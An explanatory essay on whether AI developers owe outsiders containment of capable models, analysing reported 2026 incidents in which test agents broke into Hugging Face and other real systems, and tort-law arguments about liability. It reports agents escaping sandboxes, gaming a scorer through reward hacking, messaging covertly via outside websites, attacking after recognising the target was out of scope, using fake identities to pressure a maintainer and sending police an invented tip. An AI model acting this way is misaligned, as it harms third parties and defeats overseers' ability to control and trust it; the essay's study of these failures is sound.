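# Developers' responsibility for containing highly capable AI systems, and what the capability gap changes

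## Containment, responsibility and the capability gap: what the terms mean

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) test what it can do, including whether it can break into computers. The debate over developers' responsibility for containment is about whether these companies owe it to everyone else to keep such a system within set limits, and whether that duty changes once the system can outmatch the people and tools guarding it. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and legislators all take part, and they do not always use the main terms in the same way.

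OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, several models it was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store models and data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). In August, the company referred to dangerous actions "that no human directed" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The news agency AFP reported that the developers had not anticipated the scenario, in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), published by eNCA.

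Others doubt that the incident was so hard to anticipate. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, titled her 2026 commentary *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. Two years before the incident, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) described a similar hypothetical, in which researchers are assessing a new model when a malicious program it has written escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and harms third parties. This does not prove that OpenAI's staff expected their controls to fail, but it makes complete surprise harder to claim. A July 2026 commentary in Lawfare pointed out that OpenAI's disclosure described neither negligence nor a badly configured test environment. People who argue about "responsibility" often have different questions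 in mind: whether the company intended the break-in, whether it should have foreseen it, or whether it must pay for it.

### What containment covers

Containment means keeping an AI system's actions, access and copies within the limits its operator has set. The system consists of a trained model and the software through which the model acts, such as by running programs or browsing the web. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Containing the system means preventing it from acting outside its limits, people from misusing it, and anyone from stealing its weights. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) stress in *Catastrophic Liability* that the danger starts during development, since a system can escape or be stolen before any customer uses it.

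An escape occurs when a system acts or reaches outside its limits without permission, whether or not it intends to escape or copies its weights elsewhere. During a test, the main barrier is usually a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to stop the model from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, reviewed its own tests after the July disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The company maintains that no model deliberately tried to escape and that someone had left the test machines connected to the internet by mistake. These cases were still escapes, because nobody had permitted the models to enter those organisations' computers. An escape can also occur when a model is allowed to use the internet. The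 UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave one Claude model internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Misuse is a person's use of a system to cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. Whether an incident is misuse or escape depends on what the person asked for. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a man left it to his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another customer's place. This was a small escape if the man never asked for a hack,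 but misuse if he did.

Theft of the weights undoes the other two tasks. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can watch how people use it, correct its behaviour and cut off an abusive customer. A thief with a copy escapes these controls and can also strip out the protections the developer trained into the model. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, counts insiders and hostile states among the possible thieves. Some developers give up the same control by choice when they release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

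The tasks also interfere with one another. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers often evaluate hacking skill with the safeguards against misuse switched off, to measure the model's full ability. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and that testing without them is safe only if the containment holds. A developer running such a test therefore relies heavily on its sandbox when it knows least about the model inside.

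Legislators have begun to write these dangers into law. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which covers the most advanced models, includes a model evading the control of its developer or user in its definition of catastrophic risk. The law also defines a "critical safety incident", and an analysis by the California Assembly lists the theft of weights and the loss of control over a model as separate kinds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has matching categories, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In both states these two categories require death or bodily injury, so neither would cover an escape that caused a stranger only data loss and repair work.

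### Who does what, and four meanings of "responsible"

Four roles recur in disputes over containment. The developer trains the model, the tester evaluates it, the deployer uses it in a product or an organisation, and the user gives it a task. One company may hold several of these roles. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its own models, whereas Anthropic's incidents arose in test environments supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. The UK institute was testing a model it had not built. The roles merge most completely when a developer uses an unreleased model inside its own business. Ramakrishnan notes that the leading companies already do this, mainly to speed up their own research. When a model is used outside the developer, more parties are involved. Axios describes a hypothetical business that builds an agent on an open model hosted by a cloud provider, and asks which of them should pay if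 the agent harms another company.

Calling any of these parties responsible can mean at least four things. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) take the distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, phrases them as everyday questions much like those in the table.

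| Sense | Everyday question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What made this happen? | The party's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. It need not be the only cause or the main one. |
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | A task, a moral duty or a legal duty comes with the party's position. |
| Moral | Who is to blame? | The party caused the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. |
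| Legal liability | Who must pay, or face punishment? | The party meets the conditions of some branch of law, such as negligence. |

An AI system can cause an outcome, and an engineer can assign it a task. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be blameworthy or liable, because no legal system recognises it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise. If they are right, anyone asking who is to blame or who should pay has to look beyond the model to the people and institutions around it.

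The four senses of responsibility apply differently to Anthropic's incidents. Both Anthropic and Irregular helped to cause the break-ins, since a misunderstanding between them left the machines online. Both were also partly responsible for prevention. Anthropic concedes that measures on either side, such as checking every connection beforehand, could have stopped the incidents or made them less likely. Blame is less clear. Neither company knew of the open connection, so it depends on whether they should have known. Liability would depend on what a court made of the same facts. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and in the same sentence invoked a "blameless" culture of reviewing accidents. In the table's terms, it was offering to take on the work of preventing the next escape, without conceding that it was to blame or owed the organisations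 concerned anything.

Liability ordinarily requires causation, but *What's my role?* (2024), a study of safety-critical AI, points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The usual example is an employer who must pay for an employee's wrongdoing.

### Three capability gaps

A capability gap is the difference between what a system can do and what those guarding against it can foresee, detect or stop. In arguments about containment, the term covers three comparisons, which are relevant to different questions.

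One capability gap is between the system and its overseers, meaning the developer's or tester's own staff and tools. Models have arguably overtaken "all but the most skilled humans" (Anthropic's words, quoted by Ramakrishnan) at finding and exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI's models got around controls designed to isolate them. The size of this gap matters most for whether anyone can contain such a system reliably, and for what a developer owes if nobody can. But the gap does not explain every escape. Anthropic's models got out through a connection that a routine check could have found. A company that fails to make such a check cannot blame its model's capability, and much of the argument about fault depends on distinguishing that kind of failure from one that careful people could not have prevented.

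The system's capability can also be compared with that of the outsiders it could harm. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Anthropic's incidents involved three organisations, and the two it had reached by the time it published its account had noticed nothing. Outsiders did not agree to the test, and many cannot match the system's skill. Both facts bear on why the party running the test might owe them containment and how far they can be expected to protect themselves. Safeguards against misuse can make their position worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American laboratory, but the model's restrictions on hacking-related work got in the way, so it turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

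The remaining gap is between the leading developers and those some months behind. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open models, to reach comparable abilities soon. If so, one company's containment gives defenders time to repair their systems but no lasting protection against misuse, and a rule that binds only the leaders will soon miss much of the danger. A narrow gap also helps defenders, as Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model shows. None of this settles who should answer for the escape of a leader's own model, since the damage it has done remains even if other companies soon have equally dangerous models.

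### The law of torts in brief

Most of the legal argument about containment concerns tort law, which lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation in the civil courts. A claimant needs no contract with the defendant and no statute about AI. In the United States, judges have made most of this law, state by state. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that it already applies to AI developers by default, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people they foreseeably put at risk or damage their property. A lawsuit by Hugging Face could have tested this, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the company would not sue for the time being, eNCA reported.

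Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

Strict liability makes the defendant pay however careful it was. It shifts the residual risk, the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions, from the victim to the party that chose to take it. American courts impose strict liability on a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. A July 2026 essay in Tech Policy Press argued for treating advanced AI the same way.

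Product liability covers those who make or sell a defective product. Some of its rules impose strict liability, while others resemble negligence. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours it for AI because it focuses on the product's defects rather than on developers' often opaque practices. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Axios reports that a European Union directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software.

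Product liability also applies only if someone has sold or distributed the product. Ramakrishnan argues that it therefore cannot cover a model stolen from storage, or one that escapes while its developer is still using it internally. OpenAI described the unreleased model involved in the July break-in as a research prototype that it never meant to release. On Ramakrishnan's reading, a claim over that model's part in the break-in would have to rest on negligence, unless the courts extended strict liability to AI.

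## The 2026 incidents in which AI models reached real systems during tests

A negligence claim depends on what a company knew and what it did about it. For the 2026 incidents, most of that information comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Their accounts are detailed and often unflattering, but outsiders have checked only parts of them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic admitted more in later versions of their accounts.

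### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The July break-in began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in software and exploit them. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff ran the test in a sandbox with no direct internet access and switched off the usual filters against dangerous hacking. Each task went to an agent, a separate running copy of a model. Agents based on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. Others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

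OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to stray. It did not monitor the agents with a second system that reads the text a model writes as it works through a problem, although it already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that the current version of its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

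Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. During its investigation, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. It concluded that agents stuck on these tasks had turned to increasingly risky methods. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that ExploitGym's creators suspected some tasks had no solution. OpenAI was therefore giving very persistent models a lot of time to work on problems that might have had no legitimate answer.

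The company had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. Training continued, and the research model that later led the break-in learned its habits while these routes were open. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents exchanging messages and moving through the network in unintended ways. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

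The agents' activity continued for another week. Late on 4 July, it knocked out software that many research jobs shared, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and brought up a rebuilt version. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

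OpenAI's explanation for the restart is that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message channel or understand why it mattered. But the technical report also records that responders had identified the channel on 27 June, so this knowledge apparently did not reach the people who decided to carry on. In the technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, published the same day, it wrote "should have", which comes much closer to admitting fault.

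Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read data.

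Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. It still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and advise users to change their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and The Decoder notes that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were involved.

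On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems, where they obtained administrator access to a cluster of machines. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies established that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. It might have taken longer if the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network. In its first disclosure OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but it left out the earlier ones.

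Explanations of the agents' motive have also changed. OpenAI first said that the models were trying to steal the test's answers. METR found that they already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained each answer legitimately. OpenAI later confirmed that its version made no such check, so breaking into another company had not improved the agents' scores. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, and a few refused.

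OpenAI attributes this conduct to "reward hacking", in which a model learns to earn a good score in ways its trainers did not intend. The company later found in its records that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Part of the cause was therefore how OpenAI trained the model, weeks before the July test began. OpenAI describes the incident as the result of a rare and unexpected combination of circumstances. That description fits the final attack better than it fits the warnings, which recurred over six weeks.

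METR's inquiry cannot settle what OpenAI's staff should have done. It focused on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier signs during training or the company's own investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reported that, apart from the redactions its investigators noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The account of who knew what in May and June therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, which would show what limits, if any, staff had set.

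### Anthropic, Irregular and an open connection

On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations and began its own review of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had traced the break-ins at three organisations to six runs, the earliest from April. It notified the organisations and Irregular on 27 July, although it had trouble reaching one of the three. It published its findings on 30 July.

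In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but the misunderstanding with Irregular had left the machines online. The instructions also placed no limits on where the model could look.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and hit the same company, which happened to have the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. The software ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal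 research model scanned about 9,000 outside systems and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools, and alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developer intends. On this account, people had left real systems accessible, and the models entered them because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had been told. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

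A month later, on 31 August, Anthropic gave a more self-critical explanation, attributing the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models' behaviour. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had also overlooked evaluations in its monitoring work, particularly those in environments run by outside firms.

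In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It found that the models had engaged in biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in ways that allowed them to continue, and in recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The finding rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Other copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the history of the run were much more likely to recognise real systems. When the researchers restarted the research model that had seemed to behave well, it usually continued its attack, so its good conduct in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about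 Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

This does not prove that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real companies. Measurements of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that what it wrote differed from what it internally represented. Anthropic tested several models in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is uncertain how they would behave on the real internet.

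Anthropic still believes that none of these break-ins would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. That is probably right, and it is compatible with the September finding. The open connection let the models reach real companies, but their conduct explains why they kept attacking despite signs that the companies were real. The change of explanation matters for Anthropic's position because Irregular shared in the mistake over the connection, but only Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic also acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misconduct this serious.

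The September account also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of relevant records, and the company came across the case in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

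Irregular's mistake also affected tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it about the problem six days earlier. A fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the site and operated it using credentials found there. OpenAI treated this as mistaken identity, much as Anthropic had in July. It did not report experiments of the kind that later changed Anthropic's mind.

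Two more developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Tests that allowed internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, according to its *Incident Report*. It also switched off the developers' filters. The test consisted of 122 runs across seven models. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems and discovered that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source software project. Staff ended every run within about an hour of the alert.

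A review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used invented online identities to press the project's human maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, but the agents acted well beyond what AISI had authorised. It attributes this mostly to its own judgement, saying that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is harder to excuse because the test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models had broken into another company during a hacking evaluation. The instructions also contributed,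 because they named some systems as out of bounds, according to OpenAI's account, but did not tell the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

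AISI detected the problem much faster than either company, but this was partly luck. The alert came from its general security monitoring, because it had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

Anthropic's next disclosure, on 9 October, involved much more ordinary work. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it already sells, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions barred logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account. The tip was treated as spam, and no investigator followed it up. Anthropic came across it in its logs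 on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after practice environments failed to load, as Cross (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. No official had processed any of them when the company found out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, when Anthropic had already published its first three incidents and was tightening its hacking tests. The company has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The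 White House responded by demanding that AI companies disclose such incidents, as Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*.

Filling in a web form takes no exceptional skill, so a capability gap explains little about this incident. Anthropic had given its models access to live websites with instructions that did not cover an obvious way of affecting other people. For more than two months, nobody noticed what one of the models had done.

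Cross describes a September announcement by OpenAI as revealing a similar pattern of agents leaving their sandboxes. Early that month, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents had used the site as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Three days later, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) used six independent investigations to identify more than ten further websites that agents had used for unauthorised communication. Reuters noted that this did not amount to hacking. The findings still weaken the case for relying on a developer's own account of how far its agents went.

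### What failed in each case

The table compares the cases for which the organisations involved have given some account of the causes.

| Case | Configuration | Response to warnings | Detection | The model's own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but models broke through it. Monitors used elsewhere did not cover the test. | Failed in late May, on 27 June and when tests resumed on 7 July. | Failed. The victim noticed first, and OpenAI took nine days to learn of the break-in. | Failed. About 700 agents joined the attack, some after recognising that it was outside their task. |
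| Anthropic and Irregular, four incidents | Failed. A misunderstanding left the machines online. | Anthropic reported no earlier warning. It stopped its hacking tests on the day its review began. | Failed, in one case for about seven months. | Failed, according to Anthropic's September finding on the first three incidents. |
| OpenAI and Irregular | Failed through a similar mistake. | OpenAI reported no earlier warning. | Irregular identified the problem and told OpenAI. | The model attacked a real site. OpenAI attributes this to mistaken identity. |
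| UK AI Security Institute | Internet access was deliberate. Some task instructions contained errors. | Failed to reconsider open access as models improved. | Worked within three days, through general security monitoring. | Failed. An agent used false identities to deceive a real person. |
| Anthropic's police tip and visa forms | Failed. Instructions allowed form submissions, and practice environments did not load. | Nineteen of the 20 visa forms came after the July disclosures. | Failed. The police tip went unnoticed for ten weeks. | Failed. A model invented a witness account and sent it to the police. |

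## Why the party running a system might owe containment to everyone else

Writers on law and ethics offer five arguments that OpenAI and others who failed to contain their models owed outsiders better containment. The failures alone do not establish that duty. Each argument starts from a different fact about the party running the system: it created the risk, it controls the system, it knows the most about the danger, it profits, or it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

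Three cases help to test them. In the first, OpenAI was running its own models when they broke into Hugging Face. In the second, AISI was testing other developers' models. In the third, which is hypothetical, a retailer buys an AI agent to manage its orders, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers without being asked to.

### Creating the risk

People who live together have to put up with the risks they all impose on one another. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that they do not have to put up with risks that run only one way. Two pilots flying near each other are in roughly equal danger from each other. A pilot also endangers the people below, who pose no such danger to the pilot, so they have a claim if the plane falls on them. Applied to AI, the argument is:

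1. A party that runs a highly capable AI system exposes outsiders to a greater risk, and a different kind of risk, than they impose on it.
2. If a one-sided risk injures someone, whoever created it owes that person compensation, unless there is a good excuse.
3. Therefore, a party whose system escapes and injures outsiders owes them compensation, unless it has a good excuse.

This conclusion is about paying for harm, while a duty to contain is meant to prevent it. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, connects the two by arguing that people first owe one another proper care, and owe repair when they fail in that duty and cause harm. Carelessness therefore wrongs the people it endangers even if they escape harm. AISI's agent tried to get malicious code into a software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. The maintainer had little to sue over, but on Coleman's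 account AISI may still have wronged that person.

The first premise fits OpenAI well, since Hugging Face did nothing to put OpenAI in comparable danger. It also fits AISI, which chose to give its agents internet access. A wider capability gap between the system and outsiders strengthens the premise by making the risk more one-sided. The retailer's case is less clear. If the supplier runs similar agents, the two businesses endanger each other much as drivers do, and Fletcher would leave each to bear its own losses from ordinary accidents, though a customer with no agent would still have a claim.

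Fletcher contrasted his view with one under which victims must bear the harm from any risk that does society more good than harm. Tests of hacking skill might qualify, since they can reveal a dangerous ability before a model's release. *The Domain of Torts*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that American courts use both approaches. They make whoever imposes a one-sided risk for purely private benefit pay for the harm, however large the benefit, but weigh harms against benefits when the benefit is public. On that reading, AISI would have an easier defence than OpenAI, which was also developing its own technology.

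A developer whose customer runs the system can object that toolmakers do not usually answer for what people do with their tools. This objection does not help OpenAI, which was using its own tool, but it has more force when a customer orders a break-in. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why by comparing the effort that makers and users need to prevent harm. One design change can spare thousands of users the need for constant care, so makers should guard against mistakes. Malicious users, however, adapt to whatever the maker does, and refraining from malice would take them almost no effort.

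But the retailer did not order the break-in. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* (July 2026), remarked that a tractor told to plant seeds does not break into the neighbour's shed to steal some. A developer that trained an agent to pursue goals in its own way cannot easily blame the customer for the method the agent chose. Even when a user misuses the system on purpose, the toolmaker's defence depends on the safeguards. *Operational Agency* (2026) would generally excuse a developer when a user deliberately defeats robust and reasonable protections, which implies that the developer must have built some.

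### Controlling the system

The argument from control depends less on who created the danger than on who can keep it in check:

1. The party running a system decides what the system can reach, and can watch it and stop it.
2. Outsiders can do none of this, so they have to rely on that party.
3. A party that others must rely on to control a danger ought to control it.
4. Therefore, the party running the system ought to keep it within limits.

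In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), draws a similar conclusion for businesses that deploy AI. He compares models to powerful insiders, such as employees with access to important systems. Insiders can do damage without malice, by making a mistake or falling under someone else's control. Companies therefore check who their insiders are, limit their access, log what they do and confine the damage they could cause. Nadella wants the same for models, with the controls placed outside the model so that it cannot tamper with them. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task at any time, and he warns against relying on one poorly understood model to watch another.

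Nadella argues that buying a model does not transfer this duty to the seller: "A model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility." That is a good answer to a retailer that gave its agent every password because it trusted the seller's marketing. But the comparison with insiders has limits. Companies control insiders largely to protect themselves, and most of Nadella's essay concerns an organisation's own data and decisions, although he does call for prompt disclosure to anyone affected by a failure. Employers also do not make their employees, whereas a developer makes a model and shapes its conduct through training. Microsoft sells AI to other businesses, so it has an interest in customers accepting responsibility for containment, though the same principle would bind Microsoft when it deploys models itself.

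OpenAI controlled both the model and the sandbox, so the argument applies to it in full. AISI controlled the test environment and could end every run, but it could not retrain the models. The retailer can restrict its agent's passwords and spending, while the developer controls the model's training and, if it hosts the model, can also shut it off. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this to copies that others have downloaded.

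Engineers, data suppliers, cloud companies and customers all influence what an agent does, so it can seem as if nobody controls it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that these contributors might also cite the agent's autonomy to excuse themselves. It quotes the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who hold that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

Responsibility is harder to divide when many parties are involved, but each still controls something identifiable. The retailer can answer for the passwords and the developer for the training. The greater danger is that the most visible party gets the blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the employee who approves an agent's last step may be exposed to liability while the designer of the faulty component is not. Some of the blame may even reach the victim. In *Blaming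 the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), one mock juror assigned 15 percent of the fault to an AI system, but moved eight of those percentage points to the user and the victim when only people and companies could be held at fault.

### Knowing about the danger

Fletcher allowed an excuse for people who could not have known that their conduct was risky. The argument from knowledge denies that excuse to the party running the system:

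1. The party running a system knows, or could find out, more about its dangers than outsiders can.
2. Outsiders cannot guard against a danger they do not know about.
3. Anyone who knows, or should know, that they are endangering people who are unaware of it owes those people precautions.
4. Therefore, the party running the system owes outsiders precautions against its escape.

Much of the information outsiders would need stays with the developer. Kierans and colleagues describe safety practices so opaque that checking them falls largely to the developers themselves or to testers they have hired. OpenAI could argue that the people who let testing resume in July did not know about the earlier warnings. *Operational Agency* would reject that argument, because it treats developers as knowing about any risk identified in a system's logs or internal assessments.

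AISI knew less than the developers about how the models had been trained, but it knew its own test arrangements, and OpenAI's disclosure had just shown what such models might do. The retailer probably knows least, and may have only the developer's documentation to rely on. In its case, the argument applies mainly to the developer, and suggests that the developer owes its customers warnings as well as a safer product.

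A duty based on knowledge can also reward ignorance. In the discussion of the no-fault proposal, another commenter pointed out that a company may avoid studying its model's risks if the results could later prove it negligent. The words "or should know" in the third premise partly solve this, since a company can be at fault for refusing to look. A court would still have to decide how much testing was enough, in a field with few settled standards. The commenter preferred to make companies pay regardless of fault, which would leave them no reason to avoid the evidence.

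The developer's knowledge is not very deep either. Nadella acknowledges that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. The first premise still holds because it compares the developer only with outsiders, who know even less.

### Profiting while bystanders bear the risk

Judges have long felt that a business should not keep the gains from a dangerous activity and leave strangers with the losses. In 1968 an American appeals court held that a business cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents "characteristic of its activities". Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, develops that thought into a theory. Applied to AI, it becomes:

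1. The party running a system expects to gain from it.
2. Bystanders share the danger, although they never agreed to it and may gain little.
3. It is unfair to keep the gains from a risk and leave the cost of accidents with people who never agreed to it.
4. Therefore, the party running the system should bear the cost of its escapes.

The business can pass on some of the cost by raising its prices, which spreads it among customers who also benefit. Keating thinks this is fairer than making the business pay only when it was careless, provided it can spread the cost. Fletcher objected that spreading losses is a way of distributing wealth, and that liability should depend on what people have done rather than who they are. Keating accepts that principle but thinks it supports him, because the business chose the activity that produced the accidents.

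OpenAI earned nothing from selling the research model involved in the July break-in, but it was doing the research to benefit its business. AISI makes no profit, and the public it serves may include some of the people it endangers. The lack of consent still counts against AISI, because the project's maintainer had not volunteered to be part of a test. In the retailer's case, the argument applies to both companies because the retailer profits from cheaper ordering and the developer from its fee.

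On its own, this argument supports compensation better than containment. A well-insured company could pay every victim and let its systems keep escaping. The point about consent is a stronger reason for containment, because paying people afterwards does not give them a choice about the risk.

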